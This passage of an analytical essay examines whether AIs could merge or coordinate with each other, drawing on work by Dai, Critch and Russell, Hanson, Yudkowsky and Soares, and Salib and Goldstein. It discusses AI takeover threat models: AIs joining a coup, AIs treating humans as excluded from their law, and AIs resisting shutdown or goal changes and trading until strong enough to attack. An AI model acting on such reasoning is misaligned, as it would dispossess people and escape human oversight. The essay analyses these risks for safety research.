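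If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. They could instead tell it to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan. No robot with fixed weights would carry it out, because the colour doesn't change how much either of them likes cake. With equal weights, for instance, half each gives a total of 40 and a whole cake for one person gives only 30, so the robot always cuts the cake in half.

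Dai's 2008 message suggested averaging the agents' beliefs as well as their utilities. With equal weights, the robot would then treat red and green as equally likely and still cut the cake in half, so each person would get 20.

Critch and Russell prove that, to follow an efficient plan, a merged agent must judge what is good for each original agent using that agent's own beliefs. Each time it observes something, it must also multiply the weight it gives each agent's interests by the probability that agent had assigned to that observation.

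Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A gives rain a probability of 0.9 while B gives it 0.3. If it rains, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, a ratio of 3 to 1 in A's favour. If it stays dry, the ratio is 7 to 1 in B's favour, because A gave dry weather a probability of 0.1 and B gave it 0.7.

Both agents may welcome this arrangement. A thinks it has a 90% chance of ending up with 75% of the total weight and a 10% chance of ending up with 12.5%, so it expects about 69% on average. B also expects about 69%, since it thinks dry weather is more likely. They can't both be right, but each would rather rely on its own forecast than keep a fixed 50%.

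Over time, an agent that predicts badly can lose nearly all its influence. If A and B make the same forecasts for three days, treating each day as independent, and it rains every day, the ratio of A's influence to B's becomes 27 to 1. B would then want to cancel the deal. It can't if it has really merged with A, but two countries that share an AI system might still have armies they could use to break the deal. Critch and Russell note that such a contract works only if both sides remain willing to honour it after they have settled their bets. They also assume that each side knows what the other believes, so an agent that could lie about its beliefs might bring back the problems of private information.

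Dai replied that future AIs would use decision-making methods that are "closed under" merging, meaning that if two agents using such a method merged, the resulting agent would use it too. He suspected that updateless decision theory might already have this property, though he had not thought about it much. An agent that follows this theory carries out the plan that would have looked best from the start, rather than choosing whichever action looks best after each observation.

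This reply is plausible, because the robot can follow the cake bet without ever changing its weights if it chooses the whole plan before it sees the colour. But this way of making decisions doesn't change who gains from them, so Bob still gets nothing if the cake is red.

### Agents without utility functions

Today's AI agents have no utility function that anyone could copy out and average with another. An AI may act as if it has a utility function even though its goals are spread through a neural network in a form nobody can read. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* argues that if AIs never have explicit utility functions, the idea that they could merge them is not much more plausible than the idea that people could merge theirs.

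The evidence on whether language models have consistent goals is mixed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether models' stated preferences fit a consistent utility function, and concluded that modern models have value systems that emerged without anyone designing them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that no single utility function could capture the many values in the texts models learn from.

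Even if a model answers consistently, its answers may not be a safe basis for a merger. A function fitted to a model's choices covers only the options tested, while a powerful successor would soon face options nobody had anticipated. A model's choices can also depend on how researchers describe the task. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, found that changing the wording or the suggested role could dramatically alter how much models cooperated. Two agents can't reliably average their goals if those goals change with the instructions.

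In forum replies, Dai suggested that AIs might find the parts of their networks that encode their goals and train a successor on a weighted average of those parts' outputs. AIs that could separate their goals from the rest of the network might outcompete those that couldn't by merging. Dai also argued that AIs without utility functions could still negotiate over a successor's values and build it together. Dai compared this to two people raising children, but expected AIs to do it with far fewer resources and more effectively.

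He also thought AIs with simple values would find merging easier, which would be bad for people. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can state its goal exactly, while one that tries to respect everything people care about would have more to explain and more to lose from a mistake.

### A gradual change?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, agrees that AIs may eventually coordinate much better than people. But he expects this ability to grow in small steps and points out that current AIs can't merge. If he is right, power would concentrate gradually, and people could see the harm and respond while it was still limited. Barnett also expects people to hand over control when AIs are only modestly better than humans at coordinating, so people wouldn't face a perfectly united group of AIs while still in charge.

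Gradual progress in ability can produce a sudden change in behaviour. In the example where an AI gets 45 from trade and 50 from an honest merger, it refuses to merge when the chance of a rigged successor is 11% but agrees at 9%. Many AIs might reach that point at about the same time if they used the same inspection methods. In the simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, raising transparency by one percentage point moved programs from universal defection to full cooperation. Warning signs would probably still appear, such as small mergers between AIs with little to lose, but people might have little time to act on them.

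### Same goals, poor coordination

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that merging would achieve as much as Dai expects, because agents with exactly the same values can still coordinate badly. This puzzled Dai, who thought most real-world difficulties in coordinating came from differences in values.

Experiments with today's agents partly support Hanson. The paired coding agents in CooperBench had no conflicting interests, yet they ignored each other's plans and broke promises. Merging removes the reasons to lie, threaten or hold out for a better share, but it doesn't ensure that information reaches the part of the system that needs it. A merged agent running on thousands of computers would still have to divide up work, avoid repeating it and notice when one part made a mistake.

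But better models and tools have already reduced these problems. Conflicts of interest are harder to train away, so an agent that only had to deal with miscoordination would have an advantage over a group of rivals.

### Are copies already one agent?

Copies of a model might act as one agent without merging, because they share the same network and can often predict one another. A few developers supply most of the strongest models, and if one AI improved much faster than the rest, most powerful AIs might be copies of it or closely related to it. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI agents' ability to easily share information, replicate and update their behaviour could help a group of them become an agent in its own right, although they call such discussions speculative.

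*How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to improve a computer network. It isn't obvious whether these are one agent or seventeen. The instances may share only the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or they may also share its instructions or the whole conversation so far. Counting them by their behaviour is unreliable, because two instances can act alike while pursuing different goals.

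In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares count any amount of machinery as one AI if its parts work towards the same end and don't seriously compete. By this test, identical networks that serve rival companies are separate AIs.

Some of the OpenAI agents that shared a message board in July 2026 gave up chances to succeed at their own tasks to help the group, which seems to support the idea that copies act as one. Perrault and Wilder list several possible reasons. The agents may have cared about the group itself, or they may have wanted the same result and helped one another only to get it. Their similarity may also have made cooperation easier, for instance by helping them guess where others would look for messages.

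These explanations predict different behaviour when interests diverge. An agent that cares about its group should keep helping a copy even when the copy's reward comes at its own expense, while an agent that helps because both want the same thing should stop. Researchers could also vary whether the partner will learn of the agent's choice. If an agent helps only when its partner will find out, it is probably hoping for something in return.

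Perrault and Wilder tried such tests in a simulated economy. In one version, an agent has 9 credits and must pay 10 for its computing power at the end of each round. If its balance falls below zero, the platform shuts it down. The agent divides tasks between itself and another model, which determines how much each earns. They found that different models cooperated for different reasons, so a theory that explains how copies of one developer's model behave may not explain how copies of another's do.

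### Playing against yourself

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) paired 16 models with one another and with copies of themselves. Most of the models cooperated with their copies at least as often as with any other model.

Being told that a partner is a copy doesn't always help, though. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had two different models play a public goods game for 20 rounds. Each received 10 points a round, and the shared pot grew by 60% before the two split it. In half the games, the researchers falsely told each model that it was playing against itself. The table shows how this changed the average contribution when both models were instructed to favour the group and when both were instructed to favour themselves.

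| Model | Favour the group, first study | Favour yourself, first study | Favour the group, second study | Favour yourself, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

In the first study, models told to favour themselves gave more when they thought they faced a copy, while models told to favour the group gave less. The selfish models' behaviour makes sense if they expected a copy to do whatever they did, since each player gets 16 points if both give everything and 10 if both give nothing. The other models' behaviour is harder to explain. The researchers repeated the rules and the partner's name before every round, which seems to have made Claude suspicious. In one game, it complained about the "SEVENTH reminder".

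In the second study, Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, dropped the reminders and stopped asking the models to explain their choices. The effects became small and inconsistent. These models are more than a year old, so the experiment is mainly evidence that a copy's name alone is a weak basis for trust.

Whether copies of an agent cooperate also depends on their decision theory. Suppose agent A plays the Prisoner's Dilemma once against its copy, with the usual payoffs, and thinks the copy will make the same choice with probability m. Under causal decision theory, A should defect, because its choice has no effect on the copy's. Under evidential decision theory, A's choice is evidence of what the copy will do, so A should cooperate if m is above 75%, as in the earlier example where Bob's program predicts what Alice's will do.

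Two fresh copies with the same instructions might pass this threshold easily, but copies that have spent a month working for different people might not. In the debate about *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, one participant imagined billions of uploaded copies of the mathematician John von Neumann deciding that they would do better if they were in charge. Another expected most of the copies to side with the people who had created them or worked closely with them, and doubted that cooperating would be trivial even with a near-copy.

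The evidence suggests that copies of an AI start with an advantage in coordinating when they want the same thing, but different users and experiences can divide them. A developer could remove that division by giving all its copies one goal. They would then be a single agent by Yudkowsky and Soares's test, without having to negotiate a merger.

### Would laws among AIs protect people?

Hanson sees a future with many separate AIs as fairly safe for people if AIs and people all live under the same law. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), he compares it to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property and don't need them to share their values. Similarly, he argues, people could live well on what they already owned if far more capable robots used the same law among themselves as they used with people.

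Hanson adds in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that modest savings today could support many descendants if property rights stay secure. At 5% interest, $1,000 grows to about $131,500 in a century. He recognises that richer neighbours might outbid people for scarce goods, such as houses with a sea view. The same could happen with land or energy, which people need to survive.

Even an AI that doesn't care about people might have a selfish reason to respect their property. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* starts from a simple calculation, in which a powerful AI steals property if its value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeds the value to the AI of what the owner could produce with it. Suppose the property is worth 100, stealing it costs 20, and the owner would use it to produce something worth 50 to the AI. The AI gains 80 by stealing and 50 by leaving the owner alone, so it steals. If other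 AIs punished the theft by refusing to trade, and this cost the thief another 40, stealing would gain it only 40 and it would do better to obey the law.

Hanson's view therefore assumes that AIs stay separate, need law to deal with one another, and would be worse off if they made an exception for people. Dai rejects the first assumption, and merged AIs would have no use for law among themselves. A University of Oxford lecture, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), gives a related reason to doubt that AIs would need law. People value rules partly because they have limited memories, favour their friends and struggle to coordinate large groups, so agents without these limits have less reason to value the rule of law. Separate AIs could still have conflicting interests, however, and would probably need some way to enforce agreements, even if it looked nothing like a court.

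Yudkowsky and Soares mainly dispute the last part of Hanson's view. They think it is hard to say whether one AI will dominate or several will coexist, but they expect people to lose out either way. Several AIs could respect one another's property and still take everything people own, just as a farmer can take a hen's eggs without making his neighbours fear he will rob them. AIs might also be able to inspect one another's minds or build a successor they all trust, while people couldn't tell an honest design from a rigged one.

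They compare a law that leaves most property with people to a city of humans where mice legally own nearly everything and make all the important decisions. Few would expect the mice to stay in charge, though nobody could predict when the humans would take over. The argument assumes that AIs become far more capable than people, don't care about people for their own sake, and can easily distinguish AI property from human property.

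That line may protect AIs less than it seems to. If the rule is that the strong may rob anyone much weaker, an AI that falls behind its rivals could be robbed too. AIs that expect to fall behind would prefer a rule that protects everyone. But they could also choose a rule that protects only agents able to inspect and sign a treaty, which would cover weak AIs and exclude humans.

In the market described by Hadfield and Weingast, the buyers' elders have to take each buyer's complaints seriously because the boycott fails without that buyer. AIs would have the same reason to include people and listen to them only if people's cooperation still mattered for punishing cheats.

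AIs wouldn't have to coordinate perfectly to exclude people. A commenter on *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* points out that European powers competed fiercely and still reached deals that left out their local allies. The commenter expects that even AIs that coordinate no better than humans would probably join a coup once it was likely to succeed. This also assumes that the AIs want something very different from what people want. AIs with other loyalties might warn people about the coup instead.

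### Giving AIs legal rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want to give AIs a reason to keep dealing with people. They argue that current law pushes the two sides towards conflict. An AI is its developer's property, so the developer can switch it off or change its goals at any time. An AI with different goals therefore has reason to resist, and people have reason to act before it does. They model this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, with people's payoff listed first.

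| | AIs attack | AIs leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People leave AIs alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

A peace treaty wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small deals, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing power. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies can. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each side, slightly more than a successful attack.

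Peace and war are then both equilibria. The game is now a stag hunt, in which each side needs to trust the other. If long-run trade is worth T to each side, trading is better than attacking only if the chance that the other side will trade is above 1,000/(T − 4,000).

| Number of trades | Value of trade to each side | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,333 | 9,999 | 17% |

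Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AIs the rights early, while people can still control them without doing so. People would give up some of what the AIs produce, all of which they could otherwise keep, so AIs would have reason to take the grant as a sincere sign of cooperation. Courts could also deter AIs that own property by fining them, whereas an AI that already expects its owner to delete it has nothing to lose.

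The model leaves out the chance that trade will end. Salib and Goldstein expect that including it would usually just increase the number of trades needed. But if every trade has a 0.1% chance of being the last, the expected value of all future trade is only 3/0.001 = 3,000, however long the two sides have already traded. An attack on an unsuspecting partner, worth 5,000, would then be better. An AI could also trade peacefully until it was strong enough to win, and then attack. Salib and Goldstein would therefore pair rights with duties, such as a ban on AIs improving themselves without human oversight. They would not give AIs a general right to privacy or to copy themselves.

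The argument assumes that the AIs have moderate power, so people can't easily control them, but the AIs can't defeat people without significant losses. It also assumes that people still have a comparative advantage in some work, meaning they give up less than AIs do by spending time on it. Suppose an AI can use a computer for research worth 100 or to run a robot that does maintenance worth 10. Even if the robot is better at maintenance than any person, the AI gains by paying someone 5 to do it and using the computer for research.

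This advantage disappears if people use up something the AI values more than their work. Suppose a maintenance worker's labor is worth 10 to the AI, but the energy that keeps the worker alive could power research worth 20. The AI would rather have the energy. A critic of the proposal argues that this will happen quickly, because developers can manufacture new AI workers like other goods. Salib and Goldstein reply that computing power may remain scarce for a long time and that very capable AIs would have the most to lose by wasting it on simple jobs.

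Salib and Goldstein also warn that if AIs can easily coordinate with many copies of themselves, legal rights may no longer give them a reason to remain peaceful. Merging into one agent would create the same danger.

| | People can do useful work for AIs | People have nothing AIs want to buy |
|---|---|---|
| **Several separate AIs** | People can deal with another AI if one cheats them | People depend on whether the AIs' law covers them |
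| **One merged AI** | People can trade only on the merged AI's terms | People depend on the merged AI's goals |

Even the last case needn't be a disaster. If one of the merging AIs cared about people, the successor would give their interests some weight. Suppose that weight is 10% and the benefit from each goal grows with the square root of the resources spent on it. The merged AI would then spend about 1.2% of its resources on people, which could be plenty if it controlled vastly more than people own today. But if benefits grew in proportion to resources, it might spend nothing on them. The AI that cared about people would also have to be strong enough for the others to want it in the merger.
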